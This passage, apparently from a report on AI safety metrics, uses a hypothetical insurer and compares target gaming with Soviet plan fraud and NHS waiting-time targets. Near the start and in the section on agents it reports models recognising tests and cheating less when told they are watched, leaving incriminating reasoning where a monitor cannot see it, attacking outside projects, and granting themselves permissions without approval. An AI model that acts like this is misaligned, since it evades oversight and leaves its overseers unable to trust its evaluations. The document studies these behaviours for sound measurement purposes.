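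Developers usually look for a model's awareness of being tested by searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests. The number of remarks can fall because the model mentions tests less often, even if it still recognises them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When the institute asked Claude Opus 4.6 after an interaction whether it had been a test, the model identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Anyone who tracked only the unprompted mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Donnelly and colleagues also trained a model to mark when it recognised a test, but none of their methods reliably predicted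 the marks from the model's internal activity.

Recognition is a problem for a dashboard only if it changes behaviour, and here the evidence is mixed.

The largest effect comes from a small experiment by peralice (2026), described in the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Claude Fable 5.2 had a task that it could cheat on, and it did so in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

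In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that compares models in chat and in control of a robot, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation. In one episode, a model wrote that it was probably in a test, but guessed that the testers wanted it to go ahead and acted unsafely. Anthropic reported that suspecting a test had only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour. Other research cited by Donnelly and colleagues found that adding or removing remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models had at most small effects on their answers.

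Developers publish more about how often newer models recognise tests than about how this affects the models' behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's reviewers linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Yet Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, found remarks about being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Developers have sometimes withheld results for this reason. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic explaining that it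 would not publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised all three scenarios as tests.

If the insurer's systems recognised half of the test prompts and never broke a rule on those, a true rate of 4% would be measured as 2%. The gap might be smaller in practice, because a real fraudster's message can also look like a test prompt and make the model equally careful.

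### Assessment coverage

For the insurer,

coverage = systems with a completed assessment ÷ systems in the register = 48 ÷ 50 = 96%.

The dashboard counts every system equally, so it would look the same whether the two systems without an assessment were the assistant and the claims agent or two document sorters.

A company can easily change its assessment coverage, the share of registered AI systems that have been assessed, by changing which systems are on the register. Suppose 48 of 50 registered systems have been assessed. If a governance analyst registers 50 minor spreadsheet tools and completes a short form for each, coverage rises to 98 out of 100, although the same two systems still lack an assessment. Removing those two from the register, perhaps because they are "under review", raises coverage to 100%. If the analyst instead searches the company and finds ten AI tools that nobody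 had registered, coverage falls to 48 out of 60, or 80%, even though the company now knows more about its risks.

An assessment marked "completed" may be a two-day examination or a form that a product manager filled in quickly. It may also date from before the vendor replaced the underlying model. If the insurer doesn't require a new assessment after such a change, its assessment coverage stays at 96% while the assessments go out of date.

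### Incident count

Incident figures depend on how many harmful events happen and how many of them get as far as the dashboard:

incidents = harmful events × share noticed × share reported × share confirmed.

The insurer's three incidents could come from 40 harmful events if people noticed half of them and reported 30% of the ones they noticed, and staff confirmed half of the reports. If busy customer-service staff then reported only 20% of what they noticed, the count for the same 40 events would fall to two. If a simpler form instead doubled the reporting rate from 30% to 60%, the count would rise to six. A falling count may therefore mean fewer harmful events or worse reporting, and the definition of "harmful" can also change between quarters.

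The count has no denominator, so three incidents in 10,000 claims look the same as three in 100,000. It is also noisy. Even with perfect reporting, three incidents in a quarter would be compatible with a long-run quarterly average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8. The insurer could have one incident next quarter and five the quarter after with no change in its systems.

OpenAI avoided some of these problems by giving two models the same 54,218 past coding tasks in a simulation. Its monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference can't come from one model having more work, but it could come partly from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. The monitor relies on the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there.

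### Time to close findings

The insurer calculates

time to close = median of (closing date − opening date), for findings closed this quarter.

The median time to close findings excludes those still open, so it can improve when a team fixes less. Suppose a team closes nine findings after 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 30, 60, 90 and 120 days. The median is 12 days. If the team had left the four slowest ones open, the median would have been 8 days.

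The start and end dates also depend on definitions. The clock may start when a tester discovers the problem or when a manager accepts the ticket a week later. It may stop when customers have the fix, when an engineer marks the ticket as done, or when a manager decides to accept the risk and fix nothing. Starting the clock later or stopping it earlier shortens the recorded time without speeding up any work.

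A finding can also close quickly because the fix is narrow. An engineer might block the exact wording in the tester's report, rerun that one test and close the ticket, although a reworded version would still succeed. This fix counts the same in the median as removing the underlying weakness, and a typo on a help page counts as much as a flaw that lets strangers collect payments.

### What the measures miss when an agent uses tools

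Most of these measures are better suited to a system that answers questions than to one that takes actions. In the insurer's attack test, a rude reply counts as much as a wrongful payment. The test also covers only harm that an attacker provokes, so it misses ordinary mistakes, such as an agent paying the wrong customer when two have similar names.

OpenAI tested for this kind of harm by giving its models work in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Without a policy on when to ask for approval, GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 18.8%. With the policy, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. A low attack success rate doesn't guarantee a low rate of such mistakes. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan test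 of hidden instructions, but still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to meet a user's goals.

An agent's behaviour can also depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, the model attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the model did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). An insurer that tests its agent under careful instructions therefore learns little about how the agent will behave in a department that writes its own.

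Other problems don't yet have a settled measure. OpenAI noticed in internal tests that agents working for the same user communicated with one another, but it states that none of its measurements capture how readily they do so. In one case from its simulation of past coding tasks, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing tests. Astra enabled every available action on the helper's connections to chat, code and task systems, and turned off the requirement to approve each action. If the insurer's claims agent did something similar while handling an honest claim, there would be no attack to count and perhaps no immediate harm to report. The agent's risk assessment would still count as complete, and no one would open a finding until somebody noticed the extra permissions.

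## Setting targets: what Soviet plan fulfilment showed

Once the insurer has defined a closed finding, its chief operating officer has to set a target for how many to close. The Soviet Union provides one of the fullest records of how people respond to such targets. From the late 1920s, the state set them for the output of nearly every factory, farm and building site. A Soviet tank factory has little in common with an AI safety team, so any lesson drawn from one for the other is an inference.

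### How a plan became a quota

The Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee, chose Soviet economic priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. Most industrial quotas were in roubles of output at fixed prices, while those for food and timber were in weight or volume. Superiors judged a manager mainly by plan fulfilment, the ratio of reported output to the quota.

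A factory director's bonus depended on that ratio. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) cites a figure from the economist Joseph Berliner, who interviewed Soviet emigrants. A director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200%. Repeated failure could also do lasting damage to a career. A director who stood at 99% on the last day of the month therefore had a strong reason to reach 100% by some means.

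The unit used to set a quota affected what factories made. When the quota for steel sheet was in tons, mills made the sheet too heavy and avoided orders for thin sheet, which made the quota harder to meet. Transport depots with quotas in tonne-kilometres sent lorries on useless journeys. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union from 1953 to 1964, complained that chandeliers were too heavy because output was measured in tons, and that sofas were too large because it was measured in roubles. According to Time's *Pitfalls In the Planning*, the chemical industry reportedly couldn't replace its corroding cast-iron pipes with plastic ones, because any factory that switched to the lighter pipes would have fallen behind its quota.

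Many of these stories are close to anecdote, and the most famous one, about a factory that meets its quota by making a single gigantic nail, is a joke from the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. The incentive behind them is easier to establish, because the planners kept trying to correct it. They added requirements for costs, wages and the mix of products, but each requirement caused its own distortion. Pressure to cut costs, for instance, often kept factories from improving their products. Factories also tended not to make goods that the plan left out, as the multitask model would predict.

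A target of 40 closed findings a quarter gives the insurer's engineers a similar reason to prefer small findings. If the company instead awarded five points for closing a severe finding and one for a minor finding, the engineers would gain by having more findings rated severe.

### Why directors held back

The economist Alec Nove observed that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105%, but never by 125%. The extra 20% would have earned a larger bonus that month, but the planners would then have known what the factory could do. They usually based the next quota on past output, a practice known as the ratchet.

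In *Russia*, Cliff cites an example from a 1955 Soviet newspaper. The Kornevskii brick plant had cut its baking time to 9.8 hours per batch, when the industry average was 12.4. The next year's plan set its target at 9.7 hours. The plant then had trouble getting raw materials, missed its first-quarter quota and joined the list of lagging enterprises, even though it was still making more bricks per unit of equipment than plants that had fulfilled their plans.

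Suppose the insurer's team has a target of 40 closed findings, usually closes about 42, and could close 50 this quarter because several fixes were easy. If executives set each target at the previous quarter's result, reporting 50 will probably make the team miss its next target. The team is better off reporting 41 and saving the other nine finished fixes for next quarter. If those fixes are already deployed and only the tickets stay open, the dashboard is wrong but customers are no worse off. But if the engineers delay deploying them, customers are exposed for up to three more months to flaws the company knows how to remove.

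### False reports

Soviet managers who couldn't meet a quota could also lie about it. This was common enough to have its own word, *pripiski*, meaning fictional goods added to a report. In *Some Characteristics of the Statistical System*, Grossman (1960) pointed out that people often helped produce the statistics by which their superiors judged them, and called this perhaps the system's greatest defect. He also noticed that the statistical authorities could check whether a report was on time more easily than whether it was accurate.

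Scholars of that period relied mostly on emigrants' memories and a censored press. Harrison used two sets of records from the Soviet archives. One consists of 59 court summaries from a brief crackdown in 1946 and 1947, when the government held 160 trials for false reporting. The other covers 101 complaints that the party's own disciplinary body investigated between 1943 and 1962, 88 of which it judged substantiated.

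Harrison sorted the party cases by method. The last column of the table adds what a safety team might do along the same lines.

| What the manager did | Cases | Possible counterpart in a safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Met the quota from hidden reserves of equipment, land or workers | 5 | Keeps finished fixes out of the tracking system until a bad quarter |
| Reported goods that the factory expected to finish later | 21 | Closes a ticket on the last day of the quarter and installs the fix two weeks later |
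| Reported goods that were substandard or didn't exist | 15 | Closes a ticket with a fix that doesn't work |
| Joined with the buyer to record sales without goods, or to sell the same goods twice | 23 | Agrees with a product manager to close a finding and reopen it next quarter as a new one |
| Unclear from the file | 31 | |

The counts add up to more than 88 because some managers used several methods.

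Borrowing from the next month was hard to stop once it had started. On 31 August 1943, a tank factory in the Urals reported that it had fulfilled its August plan, but it did not complete the plan until 15 September. It therefore reached the last day of September with 44% of that month's plan still to do. The provincial party secretary knew, and told the director to catch up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3% of its September plan, and four days later the minister congratulated the director on third prize in a national competition. The workers knew the factory hadn't earned the prize and began to grumble, which probably led to the exposure of the false reports.

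Other managers never expected to make up the shortfall. In the last days of 1960, city leaders in Cheliabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roofs. In Ovruch, a Ukrainian farming district, a state purchasing office paid farms 680,000 roubles for 2,000 tons of potatoes to be delivered in the spring. The farms had no potatoes to deliver, so they paid the office 1.4 million roubles, the retail price, to buy back what they had never delivered. Both sides had fulfilled their plans, but the farms had lost 720,000 roubles and the cities of eastern Ukraine went without the potatoes.

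In the party cases with a recorded or estimated value, the median public loss was 329,000 roubles, but a few enormous frauds raised the average to almost 1.7 million. The average monthly wage at the time was between about 570 and 1,000 roubles. Managers' private gains, mostly undeserved bonuses, were generally smaller than the public losses. In the farm schemes, managers seem to have cared more about reputation and promotion than about money.

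Managers who falsified results rarely claimed to have exceeded the plan by much. In 16 cases where the files give the claimed figure, the lowest was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%. This fits the ratchet, because a director who was falsifying results had no reason to claim more and invite a higher quota.

### Collusion and leniency

A factory that reported imaginary goods usually needed help from the intended recipient. The average party investigation involved five guilty people, and the largest involved 76. Among the trials, groups of three to five defendants are oddly rare. Harrison infers that groups of this size were best at avoiding detection, because they had enough members to back up a story but few enough to keep it secret.

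Punishment depended more on timing than on the offence. During the first four months of the crackdown, courts convicted 242 of 249 defendants, and over the whole campaign they sentenced four people to death. In ordinary years the party settled four out of five cases with a reassignment or a milder penalty such as a reprimand. Harrison found no relation between these penalties and the size of the fraud. Experienced managers were scarce, and their superiors often knew about the fraud and benefited from it. Sometimes it was easier to let a manager lie than to admit that the plan was impossible.

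The archives are useful evidence of how managers cheated, but they can't show how common false reporting was. They contain only frauds that someone noticed, and Moscow probably selected the more serious ones. Harrison estimates that minor frauds outnumbered the reported ones by at least a hundred to one, but the estimate relies partly on surveys in which scientists admitted to minor and serious misconduct.

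Harrison found that the party cases came in three waves and that the frauds were larger in years with more cases. This suggests that the amount of exaggeration varied, which would distort growth figures as well as totals. Under what Nove called the law of equal cheating, growth figures would be right even though the totals were too high, provided managers exaggerated by about the same amount every year. An executive who distrusts the insurer's 12-day median but trusts its fall from 15 is relying on Nove's law. The law is least likely to hold just after the company has tightened a target, when the team has the most reason to change how it reports.

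Some evidence from private companies is consistent with this. In PricewaterhouseCoopers' 2009 survey of economic crime, which Harrison reanalysed, 6.6% of firms that didn't tie senior executives' pay to performance had experienced accounting fraud. The share was 10.5% where performance determined up to half of pay, and 15.5% where it determined more. Firms with large bonuses may differ in other ways, such as size or industry, so the pattern doesn't prove that bonuses cause fraud.

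### The Riazan meat affair

In the late 1950s, Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to match American meat consumption per head, which meant roughly tripling production. He chose Riazan, a farming region southeast of Moscow, to show this was possible. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) uses party archives to reconstruct what followed.

The official plan for 1959 was 51,000 tons of meat, slightly more than the region had reported for 1958. In December 1958 the regional party pledged 75,000 tons, and its leader, Aleksei Larionov, telephoned Khrushchev with the news. Three days later, one of Khrushchev's trusted officials arrived from Moscow with a request for 150,000 tons, supposedly from Khrushchev. Larionov agreed. *Pravda* printed the pledge on its front page, and in February Khrushchev visited the region to praise it.

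By October, Riazan didn't have enough cattle left to meet the pledge. Larionov called in the district party secretaries and asked each in turn whether he would fulfil the plan. Each said yes, and one later recalled that nobody was asked how. A "meat commission" telephoned them at four or six in the morning to demand more. When the head of a regional accounting office raised the question of deception, Larionov threatened to throw him out of the window.

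On 16 December 1959, Riazan announced that it had produced all 150,000 tons of meat. The true figure was 60,000. Officials had counted some meat several times as it passed between provinces, and had counted future deliveries as already made. Farms had also slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses. The campaign left the region's collective farms almost 350 million roubles in debt. Larionov killed himself in September 1960, on the eve of his dismissal, and in 1964 the men who deposed Khrushchev listed Riazan among his failures.

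Campos and colleagues warned that bad news drops out as managers pass reports upwards. In Riazan's case, Khrushchev had also attached his name to the good news. District officials needed Larionov's approval, Larionov needed Khrushchev's, and Khrushchev needed Riazan as proof that his policy worked, so none of them stood to gain from an accurate count in 1959. An insurer's chief executive is in a similar position if she has told investors that the company fixes every AI flaw within two weeks and the head of risk then brings her the quarterly figures.

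Gorlizki's comparison of Riazan with Kirov suggests that fraud on Riazan's scale needed people who trusted one another, as well as pressure from above. Kirov was also a farming region with an overbearing leader who wanted to lead the country in meat, but its officials falsified much less. Larionov had worked with most of his circle in Riazan for over a decade, while Kirov's officials had weaker ties and were less willing to lie for each other. Because the comparison covers only two regions, other differences between them could be responsible.

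Harrison concludes that once Larionov's target was impossible, lying did less damage than trying to meet it would have. If Larionov had cheated less and slaughtered more animals, he would have come closer to the target honestly, but the region would have had fewer animals to produce meat in later years. A safety team with an impossible target for closing tickets could face a similar choice. Falsely marking tickets as closed would deceive the executives, but rushing dozens of untested changes into the claims agent might harm customers sooner.

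### A bonus that rewards an honest forecast

Soviet planners knew that managers understated what they could produce, and in 1971 they introduced a scheme to reward them for being honest. Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) set out the mathematics of the scheme.

The scheme has three stages. Planners first propose a tentative target and a tentative bonus, together with three rates, α, β and γ. The enterprise then chooses its own target, which can be higher or lower, and its planned bonus changes accordingly:

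planned bonus = tentative bonus + β × (own target − tentative target).

At the end of the period, the planners compare the result with the enterprise's own target. They add α to the bonus for each unit above the target and subtract γ for each unit below it. The rates must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ, so that the enterprise earns more for a unit it promised (β) than for an unpromised one (α), and loses more for failing to deliver a promised unit (γ) than it earned by promising it.

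Suppose the insurer adopts this scheme for closed findings, with a tentative target of 40, a tentative bonus of $4,000, and rates of $70, $100 and $130. The table shows the team's bonus for each combination of forecast and result.

| Team's forecast | Closes 40 | Closes 50 | Closes 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $4,000 | $4,700 | $5,400 |
| 50 | $3,700 | $5,000 | $5,700 |
| 60 | $3,400 | $4,700 | $6,000 |

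The team earns most by forecasting exactly the number it will close. If it knows it can close 50, forecasting either 40 or 60 costs it $300. Under an ordinary quota, it would argue for the lowest target it could get.

Usually the team won't know the result in advance. If it raises its forecast by one finding, it gains β − α, or $30, if it would have beaten the old forecast anyway. It loses γ − β, also $30, if it falls short. The team should therefore keep raising the forecast until the two expected amounts are equal, which happens when

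chance of falling short = (β − α) ÷ (γ − α).

Here that fraction is 30 ÷ 60, or 50%, so the team reports its median expectation. If every result from 40 to 60 is about equally likely, it will forecast 50. Raising the penalty γ to $190 reduces the fraction to 30 ÷ 120, or 25%, and the forecast to 45, which the team would reach three times out of four. An executive can get a more cautious forecast by raising the penalty, but 45 is below the team's best guess of 50. A team that dislikes risk will forecast lower still.

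Soviet rules required α to be at least 30% below β, and γ at least 30% above it. Weitzman recommended basing β on the value of a promised unit, α on the value of an unexpected one, and γ on the cost of an unexpected shortfall. For a factory that supplies parts to fifty others, γ should be high. Weitzman saw no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set these rates.

### What the scheme leaves unsolved

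Weitzman assumes that the product mix stays fixed and that reported results are accurate, but neither assumption is safe for closed findings. Suppose the team can still split findings, and values the time and embarrassment of doing so at $20 per extra ticket. Each additional finding it forecasts then earns $100 and costs $20 to deliver. The team should therefore forecast as many as it can get away with, since it can always hit the forecast by splitting more findings. The scheme removes the team's reason to understate capacity but gives it a new reason to inflate the count.

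The scheme does not eliminate the ratchet either. If the team forecasts and closes 50 findings, it earns $5,000. But if executives then make 50 the new tentative target and leave the tentative bonus at $4,000, the team earns the extra $1,000 only once and must then close 50 findings every quarter for the money it used to get for 40. Weitzman thought the Soviet version would reduce this problem because the planners intended to fix the targets and rates for five years at a time, but the instructions also contained vague provisions for changing targets in extraordinary situations.

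Bengt Holmstrom, one of the economists behind the multitask model, found in *Design of Incentive Schemes and the New Soviet Incentive Model* (1982) that letting an enterprise revise its target in this way generally works better than a fixed target. His analysis assumes that planners commit to the scheme in advance and keep to it. That condition is hard for a company to meet, because a new chief operating officer can quickly rewrite everyone's objectives. Such schemes are also hard to design. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), Holmstrom recalls an early attempt to improve the incentives in a company's investment planning, which he calls a failure.

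There is little evidence on how the Soviet reform worked. Weitzman called it a clever innovation but reserved judgement, noting reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding it. Grigoriadis says in later lecture slides that it didn't work in practice because planners kept raising targets after good results, but the slides give no data.

### Do rising targets always reduce effort?

The ratchet, in which superiors base each new target on past results, may do less harm than the Soviet stories suggest. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (Bain, Miller and colleagues, 1987) models a manager who gets a fixed bonus for reaching a target and more for exceeding it. In this model, the manager holds back only under certain conditions, and superiors can even use the ratchet to learn how fast the enterprise's capacity is growing.

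Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2022), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used nine annual surveys of managers in ordinary companies, from 2011 to 2019. Companies raised targets after good results, as earlier studies had found. But managers who had performed well tended to find their next target easier, and a manager who expects that has little reason to hold back. Matejka and colleagues therefore reject the ratchet effect for the senior managers they studied.

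The two findings are compatible if targets rise more slowly than ability. Suppose the insurer's team builds a tool that raises its capacity from 42 findings a quarter to 55, and executives raise the target from 40 to 46. The team can now exceed its target by nine findings instead of two. The pattern was stronger where companies could make more credible long-term commitments, which fits the theory that people hold back when they expect their employer to take advantage of good results.

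These were senior managers rating the difficulty of their own targets, and engineers with less influence over theirs may fare worse. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a safety team will hold back whenever its target rises. One way to check is to ask the team each quarter how hard the new target looks.

Companies can also weaken the ratchet by basing a team's target partly on other teams' results. *Year-end slacker or year-round performer?* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2018) describes research by Matejka, Pablo Casas-Arce and others, which found that organisations rely more on peers' results, and less on a manager's own, when the peers work in similar conditions. Managers then have less reason to slow down at the end of the year, because their own results only partly determine the next target. An insurer with a single AI safety team has no such peers, although a large bank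 with a team in each division might.

### A quarterly target for closed findings

The Soviet record suggests what to expect if the insurer asks for 40 closed findings a quarter and ties the safety manager's bonus to that target. Reported results will tend to land slightly above 40. Small findings will get attention before large ones. Late in a bad quarter, engineers will be tempted to close tickets before the fixes are running, which means they start the next quarter further behind. If a product manager needs findings closed before a launch, the safety manager is best placed to object but will have a reason to help, because the closures count towards the bonus.

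The comparison fails in several places, and some of the differences are worse for the company. Soviet citizens eventually noticed that there was no meat in the shops, and residents of the unfinished Cheliabinsk apartments complained loudly enough to cause a scandal. Customers aren't waiting for a security fix, so if an engineer closes the invoice finding without removing the flaw, they will see no difference until a fraudster uses it. A false report about safety could therefore go unnoticed for longer than a false report about food.

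Safety teams are probably less likely than Soviet factories to falsify results outright. Few safety engineers stand to lose up to half their salary for missing a target by one percentage point, many can find another job, and they tend to care whether the system is safe. But it takes much less pressure to produce milder responses, such as choosing easy findings.

A more basic difference is that the Soviet Union wanted more meat, while the insurer doesn't want more closed findings for their own sake, since a safer claims agent would have fewer flaws to find. A fixed quota of 40 becomes harder to meet as the system improves, and the easiest way to meet it is then to record more trivial problems. A target for the share of serious findings fixed would avoid this fault, but the team would then gain by finding fewer serious problems or by rating them as minor.

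The Soviet planners also had a reason for setting exact targets that the insurer mostly lacks. As Weitzman notes, they had to know roughly how much steel a mill would deliver because other factories had planned around it. Where nobody needs such coordination, an employer could set no target and pay a fixed rate for results. Employees would then have no target to argue down, and they would have no reason to hold back if the rate stayed the same after a good quarter. Engineers could still neglect work that the dashboard doesn't count, so any such payment should be small.

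Sometimes the insurer does need a date, such as when the sales department asks whether the new version of the claims agent can launch in March. The chief operating officer can then ask the engineers when they expect to have fixed the flaws that block the launch, without tying their bonuses to the answer.

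## Setting thresholds and deadlines: what NHS waiting-time targets showed

The insurer could also set a deadline, such as 30 days to close any serious finding. A deadline is a threshold measured in time, so a fix that takes 29 days passes and one that takes 31 fails, even though the two days may make little difference to customers. England's National Health Service (NHS) has worked to deadlines like this for more than two decades, and researchers have studied their benefits and the distortions they caused. Treating patients is unlike fixing software, so applying the results to a safety team is an inference, but in both cases the people working to the deadline usually record the times themselves.

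### Star ratings

In 2001 the government began rating each hospital trust in England (an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals) from zero to three stars every year. It added ambulance trusts in 2002 and rated every type of trust from 2003 until the system ended in 2005. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how the rating combined about 50 kinds of targets into a single score. A few "key targets", mostly for waiting times, counted far more than the rest.

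Trusts with three stars got more freedom from central control, while those with none faced public humiliation. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) recounts that the health secretary called the first 12 zero-rated hospitals the "dirty dozen", and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs. At one zero-rated hospital, nurses asked for changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they were in uniform.

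Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland also had waiting-time targets, but their governments didn't rank hospitals or shame the worst ones. Reported waits fell much further in England. According to official figures, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission at the end of March 2003, compared with 10% of patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. In English accident and emergency (A&E) departments, the share of patients who stayed more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, although more people were coming in. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found evidence that patients were also more satisfied.

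Bevan and Hamblin cite research showing that differences in total funding don't explain the gap between the four countries. They can't say how much of the English improvement came from shame and how much from chief executives' fear of dismissal.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

The ambulance figures show most clearly where the improvement happened. Trusts had to reach 75% of category A calls (those that might be immediately life-threatening) within eight minutes. They also had longer limits of 14 minutes in towns and 19 in the countryside. The table shows how many of England's ambulance trusts (32 in the first year, 31 afterwards) met each standard.

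| Standard | Weight in the star rating | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Key target | 19 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Lesser target, dropped in April 2004 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
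| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of trusts meeting the main target rose from 3 to 26, while the number meeting the untargeted standard in the last row didn't change. That may not matter, since few people with a sprained ankle need an ambulance within eight minutes. The decline in the third row is more worrying, because the government did want ambulances to reach those patients within 14 or 19 minutes. Fewer trusts met that standard once the category A targets took priority, and fewer still in the six months after the standard stopped counting.

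Wales had the same eight-minute target, also for 2001, but without star ratings. When its ambulance service missed the target, the Welsh government lowered it from 75% to 65% in 2004 and to 60% in 2005. The service missed those targets too, though it was spending more per head than rural services in England. Scotland and Northern Ireland set later dates for the same target, and both reached less than 60% of category A calls within eight minutes. Setting a target evidently wasn't enough to produce the English results.

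Some of those results were false. The number of ambulance responses normally falls unevenly as response time increases. When inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement plotted the recorded times, some trusts showed a threshold effect, with a spike at eight minutes and a shortage of responses just after it. Staff had "corrected" times of slightly over eight minutes to slightly under, and the inspectors found signs of this in around a third of trusts. One trust had a spike at every minute, but only because its staff rounded many of the times to the nearest minute.

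The corrections explain only part of the improvement. The inspectors estimated that they raised a trust's performance by at most 6%, while performance against the target had improved by up to 20% since 1999.

Definitions were a bigger problem. Some trusts put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in category A and others more than 50%, and trusts started timing their responses at different points. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms chose a call's category according to whether an ambulance could get there in time, although the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. In 2006, after whistle-blowers came forward, an audit found that six of the 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately. Some had changed a call's category after the job was over.

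Exposure didn't reliably stop the practice either. Inspectors had named the Wiltshire ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, yet its control room later altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. By then the service had changed its leadership at least twice.

The medical benefit of a faster ambulance has no cut-off at eight minutes. In a Scottish study of cardiac arrests that ambulances reached within 14 minutes, 6% of patients survived to leave hospital. The study estimated that 8% would have survived if ambulances had arrived within eight minutes, and 10% if they had arrived within five. Cutting a response from 13 minutes to nine therefore helps a patient but doesn't raise the percentage of calls reached within eight minutes. Some trusts were also alleged to have moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more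 people within the target time. This might have saved lives overall, but rural patients would have waited longer.

A single threshold for everyone also gives the best performers no reason to stay well above it. Basing each trust's target on its own past results would address this, but trusts would then have a reason to hold back, as Soviet directors did, because better results would raise their next target. Bevan and Hood point out that weakening either this ratchet effect or the threshold effect tends to strengthen the other.

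### Hospital waits

Official figures for 2004/05 showed 96% of A&E patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Cheating may not explain all of the 19-point gap, because patients may misjudge how long they waited or start counting from a different moment. The survey also supports the claim that waits had become shorter, since two years earlier only 69% of patients had reported leaving within four hours.

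Hospitals met the A&E targets in ways that ranged from useful to dangerous. Some brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while the government was measuring. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could deal with them within four hours of their coming in, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. Some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds to meet a separate target, which required them to find a bed within 12 hours for each emergency patient they admitted.

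No one systematically audited the figures behind the star ratings, so evidence of manipulation emerged haphazardly. In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, spot-checked waiting-list data at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. A year earlier, the National Audit Office had reported that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases, junior staff had followed incorrect procedures, while other cases looked deliberate.

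The worst documented harm occurred without any false records. One large hospital had to shorten the wait for a first appointment at its eye clinic, so it cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and a parliamentary committee's evidence suggested that the true number was probably higher. This was effort diversion, because new patients did see a doctor sooner. Nobody could have detected the harm from the star rating, which left out most of what determines whether treatment works. One study found no relation between a hospital's stars and the quality of its intensive care.

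### Evidence that the targets helped

Patients' health is a better test of a deadline than the waiting times hospitals record. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), by the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, estimated what A&E waits would have been without the four-hour target. The target shortened the affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their mortality by about 14%. As critics had feared, it also distorted medical decisions, with doctors ordering more treatment in A&E and admitting more people to hospital, which cost money. The economists found suggestive evidence that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved the lives, and concluded that the benefit was worth the cost.

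Steven Kelman and John Friedman's *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009) tested whether hospitals had met the four-hour target by neglecting other work or manipulating the figures. It found large improvements in waiting times and no evidence of either problem, which counts against the view that targets merely move effort around. But a statistical study of many hospitals could easily miss harm like that at the eye clinic, which was severe but fell on a few patients in one department.

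Other research suggests that measurement without consequences achieves little. Judith Hibbard and her colleagues tested a report that ranked 24 hospitals in Wisconsin by quality of care. They publicised the results widely, gave managers at a second group of hospitals a private report, and gave a third group nothing. The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups. Their managers didn't expect to lose patients over the report, and they didn't lose them. Managers of the hospitals that had done badly acted because they were worried about their reputation.

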